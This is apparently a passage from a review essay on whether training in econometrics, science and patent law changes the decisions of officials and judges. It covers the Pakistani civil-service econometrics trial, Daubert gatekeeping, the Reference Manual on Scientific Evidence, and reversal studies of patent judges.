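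The two studies disagree about elected commissioners. Azgad-Tromer and Talley report that fully elected commissions award over a point less than appointed ones, but the gap appears only when they compare each state with itself over time, and few states change how they choose commissioners. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, with four times as many cases, find that elected commissions award slightly more, if anything. This disagreement bears on the estimated effect of the finance day, which relies on the same kind of within-state comparison in Azgad-Tromer and Talley's smaller dataset.

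### A lottery for a statistics textbook

For *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) ran a trial in Pakistan that used a lottery to decide which officials would study econometrics. These are the statistical methods economists use to work out what causes what. The lottery avoided the problem of officials choosing for themselves whether to attend. Mehmood later worked on the JudgeGPT trial with other colleagues, and Chen is one of the three economists behind the Manne study.

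The trainees were about 200 new entrants to Pakistan's elite civil service, chosen by an exam that roughly 15,000 people take each year. They were not senior officials, although a favourable World Bank blog post about the trial is titled *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* The trial paper calls them deputy ministers, but their average age was about 27, and a companion study, *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), describes such officials as junior. This matters for any comparison with judges, who have had decades longer to form their habits.

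In October 2020 each official chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics*, by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, is an undergraduate introduction to randomised trials and to the methods economists use when a trial is impossible. *Mindsight* is a self-help book that served as placebo training. Officials who asked for the econometrics book had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who asked for the self-help book had a 15% chance of getting the econometrics book instead. Mehmood and colleagues could then compare officials who had made the same choice but received different books, so a prior taste for statistics could not explain any difference between them.

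The officials wrote a summary of every chapter and an essay on how they would use the book in their jobs, each about 1,500 words long, and their marks went on their training records. The best essays won plaques and shopping vouchers worth up to $150. In March 2021 each group met online for presentations by the winners, a half-hour video lecture by one of their book's authors and a discussion. Because of the pandemic, the officials were at home across the country, which made it harder for the two groups to share information.

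The exam results are the best evidence that the training worked. The academy, not the researchers, set the exams, and the marks influence the officials' postings. About six months after the lottery, the econometrics group scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy. A gain of 0.8 would lift an official from the middle of the class to about the 79th percentile, and 0.5 to about the 69th. The research methods exam covered hypothesis testing and regression, so the econometrics group had in effect been preparing for it. The public policy exam used case studies of past decisions and overlapped less with the book. Marks for teamwork did not change, though the margin of error is about 0.4 standard deviations either way.

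Officials who had asked for the self-help book seem to have gained about as much from econometrics as those who had wanted econometrics, and officials with weak maths scores about as much as those with strong ones. The groups are small, so these comparisons could miss real differences. Still, they are more encouraging about compulsory lessons than the Manne study, which covers only volunteers.

The econometrics group's essays also contained far more phrases such as "correlation is not causation", which the World Bank post treats as a sign that the officials were doing more than just agreeing with what they were taught. This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because one of the two essays was a summary of the assigned book, and people summarising a book on causation will mention causation more than people summarising a book on personal transformation.

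### Stated choices and real ones

The trial's most striking results concern evidence and policy, but most come from questions about a hypothetical situation. The table separates these from outcomes with real consequences and compares the econometrics group with the self-help group.

| Outcome | Result | Stated or real |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of quantitative evidence, rated from 1 to 5 | 1.5 higher, from about 3 | Stated opinion |
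| Would run a randomised trial before launching a policy | 22 percentage points more, from 40% | Stated, imagined situation |
| Public money they would spend on trial results | About $4,800 more, from $1,400 | Stated, imagined situation |
| Public money they would spend on correlational data | About $340 less, from $700 | Stated, imagined situation |
| Choosing a policy that a trial supports | 80% against 40%, among those who had underrated it | Stated, modelled on a real decision |
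| Exam marks | 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher | Real |
| Visiting an orphanage or volunteering in a poor school | No clear change | Real |
| Budget recommendations a year later | Twice as likely to back policies with trial evidence | Real, but reported only in slides |

In May 2021, the officials answered questions about money and policy by imagining that they ran Kuchlak, a poor town in Balochistan. They could pay for computer labs in its schools or for treating the pupils for intestinal worms, a choice that officials of similar rank actually faced at the time. They said how much they would spend, from their own pockets and from public funds, on three kinds of information: a randomised trial, figures comparing schools that already had one programme or the other, and the advice of a senior bureaucrat.

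The econometrics group offered much more public money for the trial and about half as much for the comparison of schools. Their offers for the bureaucrat's advice did not change. Nobody seems to have had to pay, and the researchers labelled these amounts "stated" in later slides. The question also told officials that schools with computer labs had done better in the comparison, so they had little reason to buy it. Their answers therefore measure approval of a type of evidence more than a wish to learn something. The reported 300% rise for trials was measured before the officials had read any results. Afterwards the econometrics group still offered more, but the rise was about 150%, because the self-help group had by then quadrupled its offer.

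The officials then read a short summary of a trial in Kenya in which deworming raised hourly earnings by 13% twenty years later. Both groups had expected about 5%. The econometrics group raised its estimate towards 13%, while the self-help group barely changed its estimate. Among officials who had expected less than 13%, training doubled the share who chose deworming, from 40% to 80%. Mehmood and colleagues had told everyone that they suggested the computer labs, "given IT is the future", so that officials who wanted to please them would choose the labs. That was a sensible precaution, but officials who had spent months on a book about trials and then received a trial result could probably guess the purpose of the exercise.

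The summary wrongly told the officials that dewormed children had gained up to three additional years of schooling. The Kenyan researchers had compared children who received two or three additional years of deworming with children who received less. Health researchers have also argued for years about how far the benefits found in Kenya apply elsewhere. The trained officials could not have spotted the mistake from the summary, and they were the ones who acted on it. A course can teach officials to give more weight to randomised trials, but they will mostly read about trials in summaries written by someone else.

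The most important result comes from *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023), a set of conference slides with the same title as the paper. A year after the training, the econometrics group was twice as likely to recommend funding for policies with trial evidence behind them, and recommended three times as much money. Recommendations on policies without such evidence did not change. These figures come from external audits of the officials' work, so they describe real duties, but they measure recommendations, not actual spending. The slides don't explain how the researchers decided which policies had trial evidence, or how many recommendations each official made.

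It is also unclear how much of the change was better judgement. Mehmood and colleagues describe what they taught as a "school of thought", and the officials adopted its preferences along with its methods. Preferring trials is sound when a trial is possible, but no agency can run a randomised trial of a merger, and nobody will deliberately expose people to a suspect chemical for thirty years. The book covers methods for such cases, but the questions mostly tested whether officials preferred trials. Training made officials 22 points more likely to choose a trial and 15 points more likely to pick the right reason for choosing one, though the second effect was significant only at the 10% level. The difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if some officials had learned to prefer trials without learning why.

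The econometrics group showed no sign of caring less about fairness, a common worry about economics training. Given a choice between visiting an orphanage and hearing a lecture from a senior official, they chose the orphanage about as often as the others. Experiments with students, such as the Yale study of instructors, suggest that economics can make people care less about fairness. Econometrics may differ from the economics in those experiments because it covers how to measure effects and not so much which effects are worth having.

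More than five years after the training, the trial does not appear among the seven published papers on Mehmood's online list, or among the three for which journals have requested revisions, one of which reports a trial of AI education in Pakistan. The list also includes four unnamed papers under review. Independent researchers have written replication reports on two of Mehmood's other papers, but the list shows none for this trial. The companion trial of altruism training appeared in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2024.

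### Telling officials the answer

Researchers can bring evidence into policy by teaching officials to judge it or by simply telling them the results. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports two experiments on telling officials the results, conducted with mayors and other representatives of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more highly, though they had not been given a statistics course. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that letters reminding people to pay their taxes are cheap and effective. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

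That is a change in actual policy, which makes it stronger evidence than the choice between deworming and computers. It seems to conflict with the Pakistani result, in which untrained officials read about a trial and hardly changed their beliefs, but the tasks were different enough to explain this. Any mayor can see why a reminder letter might work, and a mayor gains from higher tax receipts. The link between worm tablets and wages twenty years later is harder to believe, and the Pakistani officials had no stake in the answer. Training may matter most when a finding is surprising, because an official who can't judge how researchers reached it has little reason to accept it.

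A second Pakistani trial could test this more directly. Half of its 230 tax officers received the econometrics training, and the policy was again the tax reminder letter. The researchers also randomly gave officers a handout about the letters that described either a randomised trial or only a correlation. If the training improves judgement, trained officers should respond more to the trial than to the correlation. If it only makes them keener on research, they should respond more than untrained officers to both. The researchers planned to measure use of the letters and tax collected, rather than what officers said they would do. When Mehmood and colleagues presented the design in January 2023, they had collected the data but not yet analysed them.

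## Teaching judges science

The second Pakistani trial was meant to show whether tax officers could tell an experiment from a correlation. American trial judges must make similar distinctions, because the law requires them to decide whether an expert's methods are sound before a jury hears the testimony.

### The judge as gatekeeper

For much of the twentieth century, judges could leave most of the decision about whether to admit scientific evidence to scientists. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the method had not won general acceptance among scientists, and courts across the country adopted the test. Liesa Richter and Daniel Capra explain in the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) that a judge had only to determine whether scientists generally accepted a method.

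The Supreme Court changed this in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs said that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects, and their experts relied on animal studies, chemical analysis and a fresh analysis of earlier studies of patients. The trial judge excluded the experts because scientists did not generally accept these as ways of proving causation. The justices held that general acceptance could no longer be the only test. Judges must decide for themselves whether scientific testimony is reliable, and the Court suggested five factors to consider:

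1. whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication
3. its known or potential rate of error
4. whether standards control how people use it
5. whether scientists generally accept it

Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". The plaintiffs still lost when the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, which excluded their experts again, partly because the experts had done their research for the lawsuit and had not published it.

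Later cases made the job harder. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a man with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited four studies of people and one in which infant mice developed a different cancer. Of the four, two found no significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and one involved people also exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony because of the "analytical gap" between the studies and the conclusion. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the majority had assessed the studies one at a time, though the experts had weighed them together. Scientists also disagree about how much weight several weak studies carry together, and a judge can't settle that by learning to spot flaws in a single study. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the duty to screen testimony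 to all experts, including engineers who testify from experience.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains these requirements. If the other side objects, the party calling a qualified expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or a judge sitting without one, to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- the testimony rests on enough facts or data
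- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable use of those methods on the facts of the case.

Rule 702 has included the phrase "more likely than not" since December 2023. Capra, who has helped draft the evidence rules since 1996, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that many courts had been leaving doubts about an expert's data or reasoning to the jury. The drafters also wanted to stop forensic experts from overstating their conclusions, for example by claiming a zero error rate for a method that depends on the examiner's visual judgment. In 2025 the full Federal Circuit relied on the amendment in *EcoFactor v. Google*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, welcomed the decision as a signal to trial judges.

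Stricter gatekeeping of expert evidence tends to help companies in injury suits and defendants in criminal trials. Plaintiffs in injury suits usually need an expert to prove causation, so excluding the expert often ends the case. In criminal trials, the prosecution calls most of the forensic experts. A judge who learns to recognise weak science should therefore become tougher on both plaintiffs and prosecutors. But Capra writes that most courts have kept to their precedents on forensic evidence despite critical reports from the National Academy of Sciences and the president's science advisers.

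### What judges understand

Soon after *Daubert*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues interviewed a representative sample of 400 state judges by telephone for *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001), the best-known survey of judges' scientific knowledge. Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test it could fail. Only 4% clearly understood error rates. The judges gave most weight to general acceptance, the old test.

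Error rates matter in forensic evidence. Suppose an examiner wrongly declares a match in 1 out of 100 comparisons. If the police compare a bullet with one suspect's gun, the risk of a false match is 1%. If they compare it with 500 guns, they should expect about five false matches.

The 4% figure may understate what judges can do in a real case. In *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014), John Meixner and Shari Diamond argue that judges often consider error without mentioning a rate, by asking what could have gone wrong in the expert's method. A judge who does this competently may still struggle to define "error rate" when asked by telephone.

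Experiments in which judges assess a piece of research come closer to the real task. In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) sent 144 Florida judges a description of a study that a social psychologist wanted to present in a sexual harassment case. Some versions described a sound study. Others described a study that had no control group, allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence the results, or contained a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. Kovera and McAuliff also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

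Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony, and neither the study's flaws nor peer review affected that decision. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher, and the confounded one lower, than judges without it. But they were no better at marking down a study that had no control group or was open to experimenter bias. Training was not randomly assigned, so the trained judges may already have been more interested in science.

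Newer work is not much more encouraging. In 2019 Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera varied the quality of the psychological testing behind an expert's opinion and found that it had little effect on judges, attorneys and mock jurors, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports that Richard Wise and Martin Safer gave a 14-question test on eyewitness testimony to 160 American judges, who scored 55% on average. Many did not know that a witness's confidence at trial is a weak guide to accuracy. Years of experience as a lawyer or judge made no difference. The judges were also reluctant to let experts explain the subject to juries.

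*Judges and forensic science education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 164 judges from 39 states who had attended programs at the National Judicial College. The judges rated DNA the most reliable kind of forensic evidence and bite marks and shoeprints the least, roughly in line with scientific reviews. On average they underestimated the error rates of most methods, but by less than lawyers, lay people and some forensic practitioners did. Recognising errors in an actual report seems to be harder. Research by de Roo and colleagues, summarised in the DNA review *Current state*, found that prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges struggled to spot flawed forensic reports and scrutinised reports from well-known institutions less.

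Surveys about AI evidence have so far measured judges' experience more than their understanding. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education arm of the federal courts, asked federal trial-level judges whether a litigant had ever challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 931 judges replied, 45% of those asked, and 15 of them said yes. The count excludes fakes that nobody noticed. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings had led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI produced them.

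### What the courses change

No published study appears to have compared judges' rulings before and after a course in science, statistics, forensics or neuroscience with those of a credible comparison group. CSAFE, a forensic research centre at Iowa State University, summarised the Garrett survey in *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2025), which describes the effectiveness of extra training as unknown.

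Science courses for judges have existed for years. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs a week-long school where judges do laboratory work, learn why measurements are always uncertain, and finish with a mock hearing on whether to admit scientific evidence. A program called ASTAR gave free science training to about 200 judges in its first two years. The Dana Foundation, which supports neuroscience education, evaluated its seminars by asking judges what they thought of them. One judge on a mental health court said the training was a "bank of knowledge" that they often drew on without realising it. If so, the judge's own account can't show which decisions the training changed.

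The Garrett survey comes closest to evidence on rulings, but it shows only a correlation. Judges with more forensic training were more likely to see themselves as active gatekeepers and reported excluding a higher share of forensic evidence. However, training was not linked to how reliable judges thought the various forensic methods were. If it had taught them which methods are weak, their ratings should have differed. It seems more likely that training raised judges' confidence rather than their knowledge, or that sceptical judges sought out more training. The exclusion rates also rely on the judges' memories.

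Scientific information in a case can change the sentence. Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues gave 181 judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, about a psychopath convicted of a violent crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brain science's day in court* (2012). Judges who also read expert testimony on the biological causes of psychopathy chose sentences averaging just under 13 years, compared with nearly 14 for the others. The British Psychological Society reported that the testimony could raise or lower sentences, since judges might consider the man less to blame but also more dangerous. But the judges were responding to evidence about one defendant, while a course would have to change how they weigh such evidence in general.

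A longer education in science may go with different views about punishment. In *A jury of scientists*, Thomaidou and Berryessa (2022) found that graduates in biological and behavioural sciences chose milder sentences than other graduates, even in a case with no neurobiological evidence. They had no such evidence to interpret, so the difference probably came from their values, such as their beliefs about free will. The participants weren't judges, and people who choose to study behaviour may be more lenient to start with.

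Judges who take a science course are hard to compare with those who don't, because they volunteer or their courts choose them. Courts chose the judges for ASTAR, according to the ABA Journal's *Science School for Jurists*. Rulings on experts are also fairly rare, because a judge need not examine an expert's reliability unless the other side objects, and many disputes settle first. If lawyers learn that a judge has become stricter, they may hire better experts or settle, so the judge's exclusion rate may not change even if the course worked.

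If judges exclude 30% of challenged experts and a course raises this to 35%, researchers would need about 1,400 rulings by trained judges and as many by untrained ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At five such rulings per judge a year, a class of 30 would take about nine years to produce enough, and longer if each judge tends to rule the same way each time. The 200 ASTAR judges could have produced enough in under two years if their courts had nominated 400 judges and chosen by lot which half to train.

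Even then, the exclusion rate would not show whether the judges were excluding the right experts. Testing judges on cases with a known right answer, like the simulated pollution rules that could test an economics course, would show this and cost much less than collecting thousands of rulings. The mock hearing Los Alamos already holds would be a natural place to try such cases.

### Teaching by handbook

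The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* probably reaches more judges than any of these courses. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies jointly produce it, and the Center gives printed copies to federal judges. The first edition appeared in 1994, the year after *Daubert*. The fourth (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) came out on 31 December 2025 and has 1,682 pages. Its 44 listed contributors include Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the foreword, the economist David Card, and Brandon Garrett, who led the forensic survey.

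Each guide explains the basics of a field, the issues experts often dispute and how courts have handled them. The subjects include statistics, epidemiology, toxicology and DNA identification. New authors rewrote some of the older guides from scratch, and the rest were extensively revised. The fourth edition adds guides to eyewitness identification, computer science and AI, though the Center has since withdrawn a chapter on climate science.

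Judges use the Manual mainly as a reference when a case requires it. ProPublica (2026) reports that law clerks and Supreme Court justices rely on it widely. Bexis, who writes a blog on drug and medical device law, notes that both sides cite it when they argue about experts under Rule 702. Schachtman Law describes how Judge Nancy Rosenstengel held four days of hearings on a statistician's evidence, read the underlying papers and the Manual, and wrote a 97-page ruling against him. She worked hard on the case, and might have reached the same result without the Manual.

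A handbook alone may not change much. The drafters of Rule 702 considered writing a manual of best practices for forensic evidence but rejected the idea, partly because earlier scientific reports had not influenced most courts. But a handbook that the judiciary endorses may carry more weight than a critical report from outside.

Researchers could test this with the new edition. Every federal judge got access at the same time, so there is no untrained group, but the content changed more for some subjects than for others. Eyewitness identification had no separate guide before. If the guide matters, rulings on eyewitness experts should have changed more since December 2025 than rulings on experts in fields whose guides changed little. Wise and Safer's finding that judges were reluctant to admit eyewitness experts suggests there is room for change. But lawyers have the guide too, so the comparison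 would measure the combined effect of better-informed judges and better-prepared lawyers.

Baker and Hobart (2025) write in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* that judges "need to know good questions to ask", a more modest aim than making them experts. They want judges to find out whether anyone is using a system for a purpose its designers did not intend, whether the person deciding the facts understands its limits and biases, and whether its output is reliable and lawful to use. If a system has helped to make a judicial decision, they want a record that an appeal court can review. The guide explains how developers collect data, train a model and test it, and covers bias, algorithms that predict human behaviour, and deepfakes.

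Baker and Hobart, both lawyers at Syracuse University, warn that the field would change before their guide reached print, though its questions should date more slowly than facts about particular systems. The guide contains at least one error. Baker and Hobart write that AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a Go champion in 2016, improved without training data. That version first learned from records of human games, and a later one, AlphaGo Zero, did not use them. The mistake would hardly affect a ruling, but it concerns where a system's abilities come from, which is one of the things they want judges to ask about.

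Even a judge who asks good questions needs a witness who can answer them. Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the output through a witness who only "pressed the button" on, say, a facial recognition program. A draft Rule 707 would hold such output to the same standards and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced it. In May 2026 the committee that drafts the evidence rules revised the proposal but recommended no action for the time being, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Some commenters had told the committee that no problem existed yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts.

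## Experience and specialisation in patent cases

In most trials, a judge who doesn't fully understand a technology can leave much of it to the witnesses and the jury. A judge can do this less in a patent trial, because the judge must decide what the words that describe the invention mean. Research on patent judges compares those who have decided many patent cases with those who have decided few, and those who have science degrees or patent careers with those who don't. Hardly any of it studies courses. Still, if long practice at one kind of technical ruling did not improve those rulings, it would be surprising if a few days of lectures did.

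### Claim construction

A patent ends with one or more claims, each a single sentence that defines what the owner can stop others from doing. Working out what a claim covers is called claim construction, and it often decides the case. The judge must read the words as an ordinary engineer in the field would have understood them when the inventor applied for the patent, possibly many years earlier.

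*Phillips v. AWH* was about steel-shelled wall panels for prisons. The claim covered panels with "baffles" inside. The trial judge read that word to exclude baffles set at a right angle to the wall, as AWH's were, and Phillips lost. Three judges of the Federal Circuit, the court that has heard nearly all US patent appeals since 1982, upheld the ruling in 2004. A year later the full court decided that the word did not exclude right angles and sent the case back.

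The Supreme Court took claim construction away from juries in *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996). The Federal Circuit soon decided to review constructions without deferring to the trial judge, although since 2015 it has had to defer on some underlying facts. Moore found in *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* (2001) that trial judges had misread claims in a third of the appealed cases.

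Schwartz (2008) studied 952 appeals from 1996 to 2007 in *Practice Makes Perfect?*. The Federal Circuit found that district judges had got 32.0% of the disputed terms wrong, and that 38.0% of the cases contained at least one wrong term. In 29.7% of the cases, the mistake was serious enough for the court to overturn the ruling or send it back, compared with an overall reversal rate for district court judgments of 13% a year from 2004 to 2006. The three ways of counting errors give different rates, and according to *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016), such design choices can change what a study of reversals finds.

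Reversal is a better measure of how well judges rule in patent cases than in antitrust cases. One court reviews every judge on the same kind of question, and losing parties appeal patent cases about five times as often as other civil cases, because an appeal costs little compared with what is at stake. They therefore have less reason to consider the judge's reputation when deciding whether to appeal. A judge can still avoid reversal by not ruling, and Schwartz quotes one who recommended this because the parties eventually settle.

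Reversal rates measure agreement with the Federal Circuit, which doesn't always agree with itself. In *Phillips*, it upheld the trial judge's ruling, then reversed it about a year later. Krause and Auyang (2014), in *What Reversals and Close Cases Reveal About Claim Construction*, found wide differences among the court's judges, so a reversal depends partly on which three hear the appeal. Pedraza-Fariña, who studies the court as a community of experts, argues that it tries to guide non-expert trial courts while keeping control over patent law. Some reversals may reflect that wish for control more than any mistake by the trial judge.

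### Learning by doing

Schwartz asked whether trial judges improve as the Federal Circuit reviews more of their work. The table groups judges by how many of their claim constructions the court had already reviewed and shows how it treated each group.

| Earlier claim construction appeals | Cases | Overturned or sent back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 453 | 29.6% |
| One | 197 | 27.4% |
| Two | 106 | 30.2% |
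| Three | 56 | 28.6% |
| Four | 30 | 50.0% |
| Five or more | 72 | 27.8% |

The 50% is probably noise, since it comes from 30 cases. Across all groups, the court overturned or sent back 134 of 453 first-time cases (29.6%) and 137 of 461 later ones (29.7%). The margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points, so practice may have helped a little, but a large improvement is unlikely. Judges also did not do clearly better after their first reversal or after handling more patent lawsuits.

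Schwartz suggests three possible reasons. Many claims may have no single right reading, trial judges may be unable or unwilling to learn, or the Federal Circuit may teach badly. Marsha Pechman, a district judge, said the reversal rate made her feel that "you might as well throw darts".

These comparisons are crude. Schwartz did not control for differences between districts, and the judges with the most patent experience tend to sit where companies file the most patent suits, which may be harder to decide. Schwartz also used each judge's total number of lawsuits for the whole decade, so a judge who eventually handled 300 counts as highly experienced even in an appeal from the early years.

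Kesan and Ball (2011) dealt with some of these problems in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*. They followed 15,264 patent cases filed from 1995 to 2003. Of the 1,189 judges who handled them, four had more than 100 cases each, and half had seven or fewer. Courts assign patent cases more or less at random within a district, so the experience of judges in the same district can differ partly by luck. Kesan and Ball controlled for the district, the technology, the workload and the year, and measured each judge's experience at the time of the appeal. The 809 appealed rulings they studied covered all kinds of patent questions, and only about a quarter were claim constructions.

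Judges who had handled more patent cases seemed to be reversed less often, and recent cases had the largest effect. In the model, each patent case a judge had handled in the previous three years multiplied the odds of at least a partial reversal by e^(−0.0247), or about 0.976. For a judge with three recent cases and a 26% chance of reversal, the odds are 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35. Another 25 cases multiply those odds by 0.976^25, or about 0.54, which lowers the odds to 0.19 and the chance to 16%. Experience since 1995 had a smaller effect. A judge with 60 patent cases over that period had a 19% chance of reversal, against 26% for a judge with 11. Years on the bench made no difference.

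That is consistent with a skill that fades without use. But Kesan and Ball found the effect only when they counted partial reversals. The Federal Circuit was no less likely to completely reject rulings by experienced judges.

The results for claim construction are weaker. Total patent experience had no effect on reversals, consistent with Schwartz's findings. Recent experience cut the chance of at least a partial reversal from 48% to 33%. Kesan and Ball then measured experience by earlier claim constructions instead of patent cases, and going from five to twenty lowered the chance of reversal only from 48% to 44%. They missed some constructions because judges often put them inside other rulings. They also had to drop the district controls from this analysis. In a footnote, they report that a set of models for the accuracy of claim construction was not significant at any level.

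The estimated sizes of all these effects are unreliable. For what seems to be the same kind of infringement ruling by a judge with little recent experience, one of Kesan and Ball's models gives a 26% chance of reversal and another gives 45%. They warn against using the figures as predictions because most of the variation in reversals remains unexplained.

Experience also made judges slightly faster. A typical case lasted nine or ten months, and a judge with 21 recent patent cases finished a new one about a month sooner than a judge with only one. Experienced judges' cases were, if anything, more likely to end in a ruling, so the time saved did not seem to come from pressing the parties to settle.

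### Trial judges who sat with the appeals court

The Federal Circuit sometimes has a trial judge fill a seat on a three-judge panel, which is called sitting by designation. The visiting judge sees firsthand how the court reads patent claims, so this is the closest thing in patent law to a short course. Lemley and Miller (2014), in *If You Can't Beat 'Em, Join 'Em?*, compared the reversal rates of judges who had sat on a claim construction appeal with those of other judges.

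Judges who later sat with the Federal Circuit started with a slightly higher reversal rate than judges who never did, so the court wasn't simply inviting those who were already best at interpreting claims. After the visit, their reversal rate fell by half. According to the patent-law blog Written Description (2014), the 2014 draft reported that the Federal Circuit found error at a rate of 15.7% for judges who had sat on such an appeal and 33.1% for judges who had never sat with the court. Other measures of experience, the date of the appeal, and the features of the patent and the parties did not fully explain the fall.

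The visitors may have learned to construe claims better. They may instead have learned what the appeals judges like to see and written their opinions to match, which would lower the reversal rate even if their readings were no better. It may also be that their rulings did not change and the appeals judges gave people they had worked with the benefit of the doubt.

Lemley and Miller think the last reading is the most likely. Their best evidence is that the fall also seems to appear among judges who sat with the court but never heard a claim construction appeal, and so had no direct practice to learn from. But there were only a few such judges, and they could have picked up the court's general habits from other patent appeals, so the evidence doesn't rule out the second reading. In the published 2016 version, Lemley and Miller still conclude that personal relationships, rather than learning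 patent law, seem to explain the fall.

Researchers could test these explanations by looking at who heard the later appeals. If the appeals judges were being kind to people they knew, reversals should fall most when the new panel includes someone the visitor sat with. The fall should be about as large with a panel of strangers if the visitors had learned something. Patent lawyers could also grade the visitors' claim constructions from before and after the visit, without knowing who wrote them or when, to see whether they had improved.

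The finding also weakens the case for learning by doing, because a short spell of working with the appeals judges was associated with a larger fall in reversals than 49 additional patent cases were in Kesan and Ball's model. The Federal Circuit's judges probably know the names of trial judges whose patent cases they review every year, and may trust those judges more. Some of the benefit that Kesan and Ball attribute to experience could therefore come from reputation. Reputation could also explain some of the lower appeal rate of economics-trained judges in simple antitrust cases.

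### The Patent Pilot Program

To develop experienced patent judges, Congress passed a law in January 2011 that set up a ten-year pilot in which district judges could volunteer to hear more patent cases. The courts had to come from the fifteen districts with the most patent filings or from districts with their own patent rules. Fourteen districts took part, according to Semet's *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*. These courts still assigned each new case at random among all their judges, but a judge who had not volunteered could decline a patent case, which then went to one who had.

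A simple comparison of the volunteers with their colleagues would mislead in two ways. Volunteers probably liked patent cases and were better at them to begin with, so it matters that *Patent Pilot Program* (Williams, Eyre and Cecil, 2016), an evaluation for the Federal Judicial Center, examined how much patent experience each group had, along with filings and transfers. The comparison could also make the volunteers look worse than they are, because their colleagues may have passed them the longest and most technical cases, which judges are most likely to get wrong.

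Because cases are first assigned at random, researchers can avoid the second problem by comparing all the cases that first went to a volunteer with all those that first went to someone else, wherever the cases ended up. The difference would still reflect the volunteers' talent as well as anything the program taught them, so researchers would also need each volunteer's record from before 2011.

MLex reports that the pilot ended in 2021 with mixed results. Anne Li, a patent lawyer interviewed by MLex, wanted courts with patent experience mainly because the current procedure wastes money. Li said an early claim construction would settle most cases, but the parties have already settled or gone through a trial by the time the Federal Circuit reviews it. A judge's skill has little effect on the timing of that review. Letting parties appeal the construction immediately might save more money than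 any amount of judicial experience, though it would also give the Federal Circuit many more appeals.

The most favourable evidence on the pilot is about companies rather than rulings. In *The Innovation Consequences of Judicial Efficiency*, Kim reports that firms based in the counties the pilot covered increased their patent-based innovation by 6.1% to 6.9% relative to firms elsewhere. Part of the increase came from more spending on research, and part from firms patenting what they had previously kept as trade secrets, which adds patents without adding inventions. It is also odd that a firm's home county matters so much, because patent owners often sue elsewhere. The result may mean that firms expected quicker or more predictable rulings, but it doesn't show that the rulings were more accurate.

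### Science degrees and patent careers

A judge with an engineering degree should find it easier to read a patent claim as an engineer would, but the only direct test of this is very small. W. Michael Schuster, a practising lawyer, found that 28 of 617 district judges had an undergraduate degree in science or engineering (described in Written Description, 2011). Eight of them had made 19 claim construction rulings in total, and the Federal Circuit reversed those about as often as Schwartz's data would predict for any judge. With so few rulings, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, so the study would miss a harm, or even a large benefit, from a science degree.

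Specialist judges at the International Trade Commission, an agency that can block imports that infringe US patents, provide a larger comparison. These administrative law judges spend much of their time on patents, and lawyers regard them as experts. Schwartz, in *Courting specialization*, compared them with district judges and found no evidence that they construed claims more accurately. The Commission can correct its judges' errors before a case reaches the Federal Circuit, which should have made their record look better, but companies may also bring harder disputes there, which would make it look worse.

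Expertise may have a clearer effect on which way judges vote. Miller and Curry's *Expertise, Experience, and Ideology on Specialized Courts* (2009) examined Federal Circuit votes from 1997 to 2007 on whether inventions were too obvious to patent. Ideology influenced these votes, although lawyers had generally assumed it did not matter in technical patent cases. Its influence was stronger among judges who had expertise in the field before they joined the court, but it did not grow with experience on the court.

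This is the opposite of what one would expect if technical knowledge simply led judges to the right answer. It fits Stephenson's account of judging, because an expert can more easily write a convincing opinion for whichever side they prefer. A career in patents may also give people firmer views about patents. The Federal Circuit has only twelve full-time seats, so a few judges could account for the difference between experts and others.

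Expertise also seems to make judges less deferential. In *Experts Judging Experts*, a later study of appeals from the patent office's own board, Miller and Curry found that judges with more expertise in the subject were more likely to vote to reverse the board. They may have caught mistakes that others missed, or may only have been more confident.

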